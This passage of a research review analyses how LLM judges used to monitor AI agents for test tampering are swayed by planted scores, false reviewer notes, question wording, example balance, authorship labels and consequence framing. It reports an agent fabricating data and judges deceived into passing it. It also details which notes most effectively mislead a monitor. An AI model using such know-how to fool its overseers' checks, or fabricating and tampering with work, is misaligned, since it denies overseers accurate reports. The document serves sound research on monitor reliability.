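| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The judges moved towards summary 1 under both sets of labels. LAO counts this shift as anchoring when summary 1 is labelled "language model" and as resistance when summary 2 is.

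Any label may make these judges pick summary 1. If so, what the labels said hardly mattered, since swapping them changed the totals by 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and nothing for the other three. Or the labels may never have been swapped, because according to two passages on the flipped condition, summary 1 kept its "language model" label. The judges would then have followed the label both times, and their anchoring to the "flipped" labels would be strong instead of absent. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The researchers report randomising the order of the summaries, which counts against a simple preference for the first one. And if the labels were never swapped, Gemma should have made the same choices in both conditions, because its temperature was zero.

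In the reveal-after condition with the direct prompt, judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts once they saw the true labels. But when Mistral and Zephyr saw labels from the start, they chose summary 1 every time, whether the labels were true or flipped. Their reversals therefore can't come from the content of the true labels, and look more like a reaction to being corrected.

The study also measures how much the judges' explanations changed when the label left the verdict unchanged. It reports an average drift of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By the study's formula, this would mean an angle of about 120–128 degrees between the numerical representations of the two explanations, where 90 degrees would already mean no similarity. Such a large difference is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The same measure gave only 0.08–0.28 when the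 researchers padded a summary or made its tone more confident.

A second measure records whether an explanation is closer in meaning to the favoured label or the other label. About 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label, as were 25–35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the others'. But an explanation that ignores the labels will still be closer to one of them, and the study doesn't report this measure for explanations written without seeing the labels. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the judges adapted their reasons to the labels, though there is much stronger evidence that their verdicts shifted.

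### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues planted earlier scores in judges' prompts. GPT-5.2 wrote one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Each prompt contained either no history, a statement that the answer was a revision, or an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer. The researchers ran every combination of judge, task, condition and temperature (four settings) 100 times, for a total of 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

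The table compares the full block with no history:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
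| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals, which reflect variation among the 20 tasks, lie below zero, though two only just do. The effect averaged −0.05 in code review, the category closest to the tampering screen, and around −0.3 in the other three categories.

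The change in score is a poor guide to the change in decisions, which depends on how many answers score close to the threshold. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by 0.25 points and its acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points, while Gemma's scores fell by only 0.07 points but its acceptance rate by 5.7 percentage points. If the tampering judge gave suspicion scores, a low score left over from a cheaper model would be most likely to change the verdict on transcripts just above the cut-off, which are likely to include subtle tampering.

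It is less clear whether the number itself caused the anchoring. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when the block appeared, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have been reacting more to the answer having already failed than to the number. On a summarising task, however, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so the number did matter there. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating the number's effect from that of the rest of the block would require a matching block with an irrelevant number. The experiment also can't show whether a high planted score raises a judge's score, because all the planted scores were below the threshold.

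### Old labels in a compliance check

These scores have no right answer, so a drop doesn't show that the judge became less accurate. To measure accuracy, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of the items wrong and 219 right.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 errors (48 items) when the prompt left out the old wrong label, and 11.3% (25 items) when the prompt included it. It repeated the old mistake in 81.5% of cases with the label visible, compared with 65.8% without it. When the prompt mentioned a revision but didn't show the label, GPT-4.1 corrected 23.0% of the errors.

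The researchers randomly assigned a wrong label to each of the 219 items that the classifier had got right. When the prompt showed this label, GPT-4.1 agreed with it on 18.7% of the items, up from 11.4% without it, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the assigned label on 17 of the 167 items it had judged correctly without seeing it.

After allowing for items that the judge already mislabels when blind, GPT-4.1 copied the planted label about 46% of the time in the first group and 8% in the second. One likely reason is that the first group was harder, since GPT-4.1 was right on only 22% of those items when it judged blind. Another is that the old labels were a real classifier's mistakes, and so were more plausible than random ones. Both reasons would apply to a transcript that a cheap screen has wrongly passed as clean. The toy model uses the same copying rate for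 easy and hard items, so it does not describe this judge.

GPT-4.1 was also a weak judge of this material, with a blind accuracy of 49% over all 441 items, about the same as the old classifier's. It never saw a correct old label in the experiment, so the net effect of leaving old labels in such a system is unknown. The results are also not broken down by class, so it is unclear whether the errors let prohibited messages through.

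### A false note to a judge that can check

The judges described so far could only read. A judge with tools might do better because it can check things for itself. Brown and colleagues tested this with four judges and five datasets. The tasks involved databases, file systems, web research, terminal commands and repairs to real software. A program or other fixed check had established whether each run succeeded. The researchers added a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently found that it met, or failed to meet, its requirements. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without seeing it.

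(The text is inconsistent about one of the judges. The introduction and one appendix refer to Claude Opus 4.6, but the methods, the results and the model settings all name Opus 4.7. The settings even record that Opus 4.7 rejects the temperature parameter, so 4.7 is almost certainly right.)

The note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, and 26% when all items were pooled. A much weaker note, from someone who had only skimmed the run and thought it might be incomplete, still overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average and 8% when pooled.

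| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, only false notes | Accuracy, false and true notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge when the prompt contained no reviewer's note and the least accurate when it contained a false one. A laboratory that chose its judge by accuracy without a note would have picked Opus, which was the worst choice if prompts were going to include reviewers' notes.

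Sonnet's robustness may come partly from favouring its own work. Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in the software-repair and terminal runs, so this bias would lead it to resist a note that the work had failed. On software repairs, which make up half of all items, the note overturned only 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts. On the other four datasets combined, it overturned 20%, compared with 40% for Opus.

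Deferring to an expert is reasonable when a case is unclear, but the judges often deferred after they had settled the question themselves.

### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter. They gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine error types, and asked which were present. The notes were about the whole list. They measured a note's effect as the share of previously unmarked types that Sonnet marked after reading it.

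The effect of a note depended most on whether it asserted that the errors were present. A flat statement that they were had an effect of 65%, while a request to check for them had an effect of 22–24%. The claimed source mattered second most, with an effect of 80% for a domain expert, 69% for an unspecified reviewer, 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. The effect also fell as the stated confidence fell, from 62% for "definitely" to 41% for "likely" and 22% for "possibly". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length.

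No trusted labels exist for the error types, so these figures measure how much the judge's marks changed, not whether they were wrong. Some of the marks that followed a request to check may have been correct. The ranking is still useful for anyone who has to pass information to a judge. "A cheap model flagged the edit at step 40; check it" should bias the judge less than "An expert found tampering", and it also identifies the step to check.

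The note's position also mattered. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt, 66% in a user message after the transcript and 43% in a line at the end of the transcript. Repeating it 25 times throughout the transcript did not increase the effect.

### Pushes towards failure and towards success

False notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets:

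| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File systems | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

The pooled rates were 43% and 25% for Opus and nearly equal for Sonnet, at 10% and 12%. Without the software repairs, all four judges were easier to push towards failure.

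In a search for tampering, a note of failure corresponds to "this agent tampered" and a note of success to "this run is clean". Suppose the notes have the same effect as they did on software repairs, the dataset most like the running example. The blind judge finds 60 of the 100 cases of tampering and clears 9,603 of the 9,900 clean transcripts. Adding the note "tampered" to every transcript would lead the judge to raise about 2,017 more false alarms, and adding "clean" instead would make it miss about 22 of the 60 cases it found without a note.

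The extra false alarms far outnumber the 22 lost cases, and they are hard to overlook because people have to read the flagged transcripts. The lost cases could go unnoticed forever, because they barely change percent agreement and nobody rereads the transcripts that the judge leaves unflagged.

It is uncertain whether the software-repair rates carry over to other settings. Brown and colleagues suspect that notes of success worked so well because the transcripts showed the agent's tests passing, which made failure harder to believe. They also mention that judges may have seen this popular benchmark in training. If they are right about the tests, such notes would mislead judges especially easily about tampering, because an agent that has rewritten its tests also ends with passing ones.

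### How the judges gave way

The researchers sorted the harmful changes by cause, using three language models to compare each judge's runs with and without the note. The main cause for the Claude judges was over-trust, in which the judge investigated as before, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files as requested, but called some of the placements "debatable" and failed the run. The other two judges more often invented a reason to change the verdict or stopped investigating too early.

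When searching for rare misconduct, the most serious risk is that the judge stops investigating too early. In one run, an agent had to analyse a company's employee database, which held about 240,000 current salary records, but it made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a minor concern.

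Opus 4.7 was both one of the judges and one of the three models that assigned the causes, so people needed to check the results. Three annotators who could not see the models' answers classified 97 of the harmful changes. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. They agreed with the models on 74% of cases. The main difference was that the models labelled 26 cases as invention and the annotators labelled 9. The annotators' labels therefore support the central finding that over-trust was the main cause, and the models may have understated its share.

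For the Claude judges, the note also succeeded more often in runs with more steps (the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23), whereas for the two open-weight judges it succeeded less often. The Claude correlations don't show that investigating makes Claude more suggestible, because hard cases need more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge that finds a conflict between the note and the evidence may keep working to reconcile them. But these correlations don't support the hope that a judge will resist a false note if it works longer.

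### Instructions to resist

Asking judges for more reasoning did not stop visible labels and scores from biasing them. In the compliance check by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis raised corrections of old errors from 22% to 37% when the old label was hidden. When the label was visible, the rate was 23%. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, a planted low score lowered its rating by 0.43 points without the step-by-step instruction and by 0.63 points with it.

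A plain warning to disregard earlier evaluations had mixed results. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on items the old classifier had got right was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was visible, though the interval for the change extends about 5 points either way. On items the old classifier had got wrong, the share GPT-4.1 corrected still fell from 30% to 23% when the label was visible. On the scored summary, the planted history lowered the score by 0.46 points, no less than without the warning. The warning raised scores both with and without the history, so the score with the planted history was 4.04 instead of 3.82. An evaluator who tested the warning only on prompts with a history would have wrongly concluded that it partly removed the bias.

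Brown and colleagues tried four measures with Sonnet. The first was a one-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable, and the second was a set of judging rules drawn from the judge's past runs. The third was a checklist on which the judge had to give evidence for each requirement. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any "fail" not based on a specific observed failure.

| Measure | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
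|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Rules from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass on fails | 16% | 29% |

The researchers stress that these measures often suppress corrections more than errors. Measured in percentage points, the warning did this, cutting corrections by 18 and errors by 13. But Sonnet had far more correct verdicts than wrong ones in the main experiment (731 against 247). At those numbers, the note without a warning would spoil about 132 correct verdicts and fix 74 wrong ones. With the warning, it would spoil 37 and fix 30. The warning therefore clearly helps against notes this unreliable, and only about a third of the corrections came from a new check anyway.

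The figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers knew which kind of note the warning had to counter. The starting rate of 18% is also higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main experiment, and they do not explain the difference. The second pass examines only verdicts of "fail", so in a screen for tampering it could remove unfounded flags but could not recover a case missed because of a "clean" note.

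*Faithful or Fabricated?* describes what appears to be the strongest protection, a procedure in which the judge writes notes with quoted evidence and can score and choose only after the notes are locked. Judges using it called 82–94% of pairs ties, close to the human rate, and no set of labels changed this much. With a simpler prompt that only listed criteria, ties fell from 71–84% of pairs to 8–22% when the true labels appeared, and most of the lost ties became votes for summary 1. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also have passed this test, just as a judge looking for tampering that never flags anything would be unaffected by misleading notes. Before relying on the procedure, a laboratory would have to show that judges using it still find real differences.

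Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt avoids the problem, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend this wherever the workflow allows it. Brown and colleagues object that it also discards useful notes. A laboratory could still use the notes by recording the judge's blind verdict first, then sending a person every transcript on which the verdict and the note disagree. None of these studies tested that arrangement. Showing the note to the same judge afterwards would be a poor substitute for human review, because the judges in the reveal-after condition readily reversed their verdicts.

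## Experiments with cues that state no answer

Many prompts influence a judge even though they contain no verdict it could copy. The influence comes from the wording of the question, the worked examples, or a remark about who wrote the text or what the verdict will lead to. Most of these cues are the same for every item, so they can only make the judge flag items more or less readily.

### Asking the question both ways

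For every transcript, a judge should give opposite answers to "Did the agent tamper with its tests?" and "Did the agent leave its tests intact?" If it answers yes to both or no to both, one answer is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without a label.

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 judges. The four tasks were to decide whether an answer was true, whether a response gave concrete help with a forbidden goal, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The forbidden-goal task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. Inconsistency is the share of items on which the two answers contradict each other. A perfectly consistent judge answers yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so it answers yes exactly half the time. Any departure from half is a lean towards yes or no.

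| Family | Judges | Inconsistency | Lean, percentage points (+ is towards yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 | 5.7–7.6% | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 7.9–66.3% | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 7.0–59.5% | −18.2 to +2.2 |

All four GPT models lean towards no and all four Llama models towards yes. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the lean comes from how each family was trained. Within the Llama and Qwen families, size makes a much bigger difference than the lean does. The two worst judges, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, contradicted themselves on more than half the items, which is more often than if they had answered at random. But larger models are not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the comments it checked for toxicity, compared with only 5.7% for the 7B version.

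A model can have a small lean and still be very inconsistent, because the two kinds of contradiction cancel out in the lean. If *a* is the share of items with two yeses and *b* the share with two noes, inconsistency is *a* + *b* and the lean is (*a* − *b*)/2. The smallest Llama model has a lean of 0.2 points because it answered yes twice about as often as it answered no twice, each on roughly 32% of items. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 answered yes twice on about 1% of items and no twice on about 3.7%.

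These rates are low, but they would matter in a search for rare behaviour. With GPT-5's lean, asking whether the agent left its tests intact would produce about 276 more flags per 10,000 transcripts than asking whether it tampered with them, nearly three times the number of real cases. The projection is rough because GPT-5's lean may differ on transcripts.

Some of the contradictions may come from variation between runs or from judges misreading a negated question, rather than from a lean. Hwang and colleagues set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, but they do not report rerunning identical prompts, and Ayyagari's judges changed up to about 10% of their verdicts on such reruns.

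Asking both questions is still an easy check. Exactly one of two contradictory answers is wrong, so a judge's average error rate over the two wordings is at least half the rate at which it contradicts itself. A laboratory could also have a person review the transcripts that get contradictory answers, which would be about 470 in 10,000 at GPT-5's rate. But consistent answers don't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that called every transcript clean under both wordings would never contradict itself.

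### The balance of worked examples

A judge may learn how often to say yes from the example judgments in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tests this with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts or rejects a model's answer to a question about a video by comparing it with the correct answer. The prompt contains four examples, and the test uses four different sets of them. One set has three acceptances and one rejection, another has one acceptance and three rejections, and the other two have two of each.

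On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of answers when the examples it was shown were mostly acceptances, compared with an average of 55.4% for the other three sets of examples. On the full MSVD-QA test set, the figures were 82.7% and 67.1%. An evaluator would have read these differences as gains in accuracy of 26.8 and 15.6 percentage points. Showing the judge mostly rejections produced no corresponding fall in the acceptance rate.

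However, the model that wrote the answers had also seen the examples, so the answers in the full test sets could differ depending on the examples. Cleaner evidence comes from 200 answers per benchmark that were identical whatever the examples. Two people labelled these answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error counts.

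| Benchmark | Examples (yes : no) | Judge accepts | People accept | Bad answers caught | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 62% | 68.5% |
| | 2 : 2 (two sets) | 55.0–55.5% | 56.5% | 54–62% | 59.0–65.5% |
| | 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 24% | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 : 3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 58% | 69.5% |
| | 2 : 2 (two sets) | 61.5–66.0% | 63.5% | 52–56% | 63.0–70.5% |
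| | 3 : 1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 29% | 67.5% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge caught 21 bad answers on each benchmark, compared with 47–54 on NExT-QA and 38–42 on MSVD-QA with the other example sets. Its agreement with people still stayed within the range of the balanced sets, because it also wrongly rejected fewer good answers.

It is less certain that the balance caused the jump, because only one set had mostly acceptances and it also contained a different mix of question types. The researchers point to prompts with a single example, where showing a "yes" led to 5 and 7 points more acceptance than showing a "no". But results on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which single example was used, so differences of 5 and 7 points in two pairs of prompts are weak support.

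The researchers attribute the one-sided effect to the judge's existing lean towards acceptance, which "yes" examples strengthen and "no" examples must first overcome. Their own figures give little support for this explanation. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the human rate in three of four cases. They also didn't record the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea directly.

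In this experiment "yes" meant approval, so the results can't show whether the judge was biased towards the word or towards approval. The difference matters for a tampering screen. A bias towards approval would make the judge miss more tampering when most of the examples in the prompt are clean, while a bias towards the word would raise more false alarms when most of the examples are answered "yes, tampered".

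The researchers recommend balancing the labels and reporting the mean and spread over at least four sets of examples, alongside a run without examples. One lucky example raised the NExT-QA score by 16.1 points over that run, but the average gain over five examples was 5.9 points and could have been chance. They also suggest directly correcting the model's built-in preference for "yes" or "no", though they haven't tried this on this judge. These measures don't make the judge reliable. Its kappa with people ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across the experiment, compared with about 0.69 between the two people.

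Balancing the examples may also be the wrong remedy when a behaviour is rare. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers in these samples, so a balanced set roughly matched the true rate. In a screen for tampering where the true rate is 1%, a balanced set would show tampering in half the examples. It is unclear from this experiment whether judges do best with balanced examples or with examples that match the true rate.

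### Safety judges that ignore their examples

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found almost no response to examples. They tested 13 judges, from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2 and including three models built for safety screening. The judges decided whether users' requests were safe or, on a public benchmark called Sorry-Bench, whether a response had complied with an unsafe request. The prompt contained no examples, two to four correct ones, or examples with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. The figures are average F1 scores:

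| Examples | Requests in four languages | Requests with recent slang or events | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Swapped labels did clear harm only on Sorry-Bench, and there mainly to a few weaker judges.

This is consistent with the video experiment, because Alloula and colleagues did not vary the balance of labels. They drew their examples from both classes, and swapping the labels of two safe and two unsafe requests still leaves two of each. A judge could ignore whether each label is correct and still be influenced by how many examples have each label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* cites earlier work that found this pattern in language models doing ordinary classification.

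The judges and tasks differ as well. Llama-3.1-8B is small, and Alloula and colleagues dropped the closely related Llama-3-8B because too many of its replies were unreadable. Developers also train their models heavily on safety, whereas few models can have learned a firm standard for how loosely an answer about a video may match the reference. Within the safety study, judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on requests with recent slang or events as on the multilingual ones, and more often on requests with rare words. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Examples and context therefore seem to have most influence when the material is least familiar to the judge, although nobody has tested how the balance of examples affects a strong judge or a search for misconduct.

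A judge's fixed definition of safety becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to use a different one. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the safety policy, for example by making any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the policy changed accuracy by at most about two points. The judges appear to have applied the definition of safety they learned in training, which usually agreed with the written policy.

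They could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't compete with that notion. Told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges sorted texts about sport almost perfectly. Several models, including the Claude ones, still marked more than 15% of real requests as unsafe under this rule, although none mentioned sport. When the prompt avoided the word "safe" and asked for category A or B, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. (That prompt also spelled out, topic by topic, what belonged in each category, so clearer instructions may account for part of the gain.)

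A laboratory with its own definition of tampering faces the same difficulty. It might count only changes to the test files and exclude code that recognises the tests and returns the expected output. A judge that treats both as cheating may flag both, and if such code is more common than edited tests, most of its flags will be for behaviour the laboratory excluded. The laboratory can check for this by having the judge assess the same transcripts under two definitions, then comparing the number of verdicts that changed to the number that should have.

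### Labels that say who wrote the text

Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that judges favour their own answers. This is hard to test, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals should rate its own higher. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then all ten scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

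Without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. No general preference for a judge's own selections remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

They then paired each judge's selections with others it had scored about equally, and labelled every selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, whether or not that was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's. Its true source had no significant effect. All ten judges showed this labelling effect, with differences of between 0.2 and 0.65 points. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 gave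 higher scores to those labelled as its own and almost unchanged scores to the others, whereas GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for the others.

In a second test, the judges scored research proposals on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Neither task has right answers, so the shifts are not errors in themselves, and it is unknown which way the label would shift a verdict on misconduct. The worry is that a judge would excuse misconduct by another copy of the same model. A laboratory can avoid the label's effect by leaving the agent's name out of the prompt, along with any phrase such as "your previous run".

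Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested a wider range of labels on six older judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each judge compared 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a set of answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The researchers attached invented labels to the two texts, then swapped them to measure how much more often a text won with the favoured label. On the stories, labelling a text "written by a human" rather than "generated by a language model" raised its win rate by 16 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 45 with Gemma-3-27B. Describing the author as "educated" rather than "uneducated" raised a text's win rate by 74 points with Qwen3-235B. Labels for gender and ethnicity shifted the results by at most 8 points, in no consistent direction.

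A label on one of two competing texts can change which one the judge prefers, unlike a fixed sentence that applies equally to every transcript. A line naming the agent would therefore also distort comparisons between agents in a screen that covers several of them.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether telling judges why an evaluation matters makes them lenient. Three judges classified 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the system prompt contained only a standard line about being a helpful assistant. In the others, it added that low-scoring models would have to be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

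The effect was clearest on borderline answers, which Gupta and colleagues had made subtly harmful. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge called unsafe, on prompts from two safety benchmarks.

| Judge | Benchmark | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
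| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The headline result is a fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, a relative drop of 30%. The average fall over all 18 comparisons in the table is 3.6 points, or about 9% in relative terms. If the tampering judge's detections fell by the same 9%, it would catch 54 or 55 of the 100 cases instead of 60.

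Gupta and colleagues report that the share of "unsafe" verdicts across all types of response on these two benchmarks fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence. Their detailed tables show smaller average falls, of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Some of the falls were improvements, because they occurred on harmless answers that the judge had wrongly flagged.

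The evidence suggests a mild shift towards leniency, but it doesn't support the idea that judges take pity on the model under review. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of shutdown to have the strongest effect, but it was generally weaker than the threat of retraining. They also expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, but on HarmBench it made them more lenient. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. A simpler possibility is that the judges reacted to the extra paragraph itself, which began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official evaluation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a placebo paragraph with the same opening but no mention of consequences.

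### Whether judges mention the cue

Gupta and colleagues searched the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-32B for words connected with the consequences and report no match in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that evaluators can't detect the bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

That zero is hard to believe, because the search list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and some of these should have turned up by chance in thousands of passages about harmful requests. The detailed tables also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. The search may not have worked as intended, so the result is poor evidence either way.

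Marioriyad and colleagues provide better evidence. Their judges had to give a brief reason for each choice, and the researchers counted how often it mentioned the label. A selection of their results shows the range:

| Label | Judge | Texts | Shift towards the favoured label, points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
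| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Human or language model | Gemma-3-27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | −3 (towards "white") | 46% |

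An invented date determined most of Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Almost half of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, yet swapping that label hardly changed its choices. Searching the explanations for suspicious words would therefore have flagged ethnicity and missed the date.

For the explanations, the judges mentioned the label in an average of 10% of their reasons, while the average shift was 18 points. For the stories, the figures were 2% and 23 points. Gemma and Qwen made more than nine-tenths of the mentions for the explanations, and the other four judges almost never mentioned the label.

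Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions over all verdicts, including those that the label did not change, so a judge that named the label whenever it was decisive would have a mention rate close to its shift, not 100%. Most of the judges fall far short even of that rate. The study also asked for a brief reason, and brief reasons leave things out without any intent to hide them. Newer judges that write out long reasoning may mention more.

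Brown and colleagues' judges, by contrast, sometimes wrote that they were deferring to the expert's note. Perhaps judges are more likely to cite a cue that looks like a respectable reason. That would fit the results for Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date far more often for factual explanations than for stories. It wouldn't explain why the same judge mentioned ethnicity.

Reading explanations helps least with the cases a judge misses, because reviewers of a tampering screen would normally read only the explanations for the runs it flags. Even if they read the rest, the explanation for a case missed because of a cue the judge didn't mention would look much like the explanation for any clean run. Comparing the judge's verdicts with blind verdicts doesn't depend on what the explanations contain.

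## Comparisons with human labels where failures are scarce

Tests with planted cues measure how far a judge's verdicts can move. A laboratory also needs to know how well a judge performs when nobody has tried to mislead it, and it usually finds out by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. A comment is invalid if it suggests something incorrect or refers to code that isn't in the program. People labelled the comments of six of the models, 5,973 in total, and found 453 (7.6%) invalid.

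The study treats valid comments as the positive class. With invalid comments as the positive class instead, most of the judges had a specificity above 96% (the share of valid comments they accepted) and a sensitivity below 25% (the share of invalid comments they caught).

Suppose a judge with those rates reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are invalid. It catches 125 of the invalid outputs and wrongly flags 380 of the 9,500 valid ones, so its total of 505 flags nearly matches the true number of failures. It agrees with the labels on 92.5% of the outputs but misses three-quarters of the failures. A judge that approved every output would agree with the labels on 95%.

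The next table applies the reported rates to the 5,973 labelled comments. The first row shows the same hypothetical judge, with 96% specificity and 25% sensitivity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity of the study's 14 judges (53.5%) and the lowest specificity (83.8%). The counts are approximate because some of the judges' replies were unreadable.

| Judge | Invalid comments caught, of 453 | Valid comments flagged, of 5,520 | Agreement | Share reported as invalid |
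|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 96%, sensitivity 25% | 113 | 221 | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 242 | 894 | 81.5% | 19.0% |
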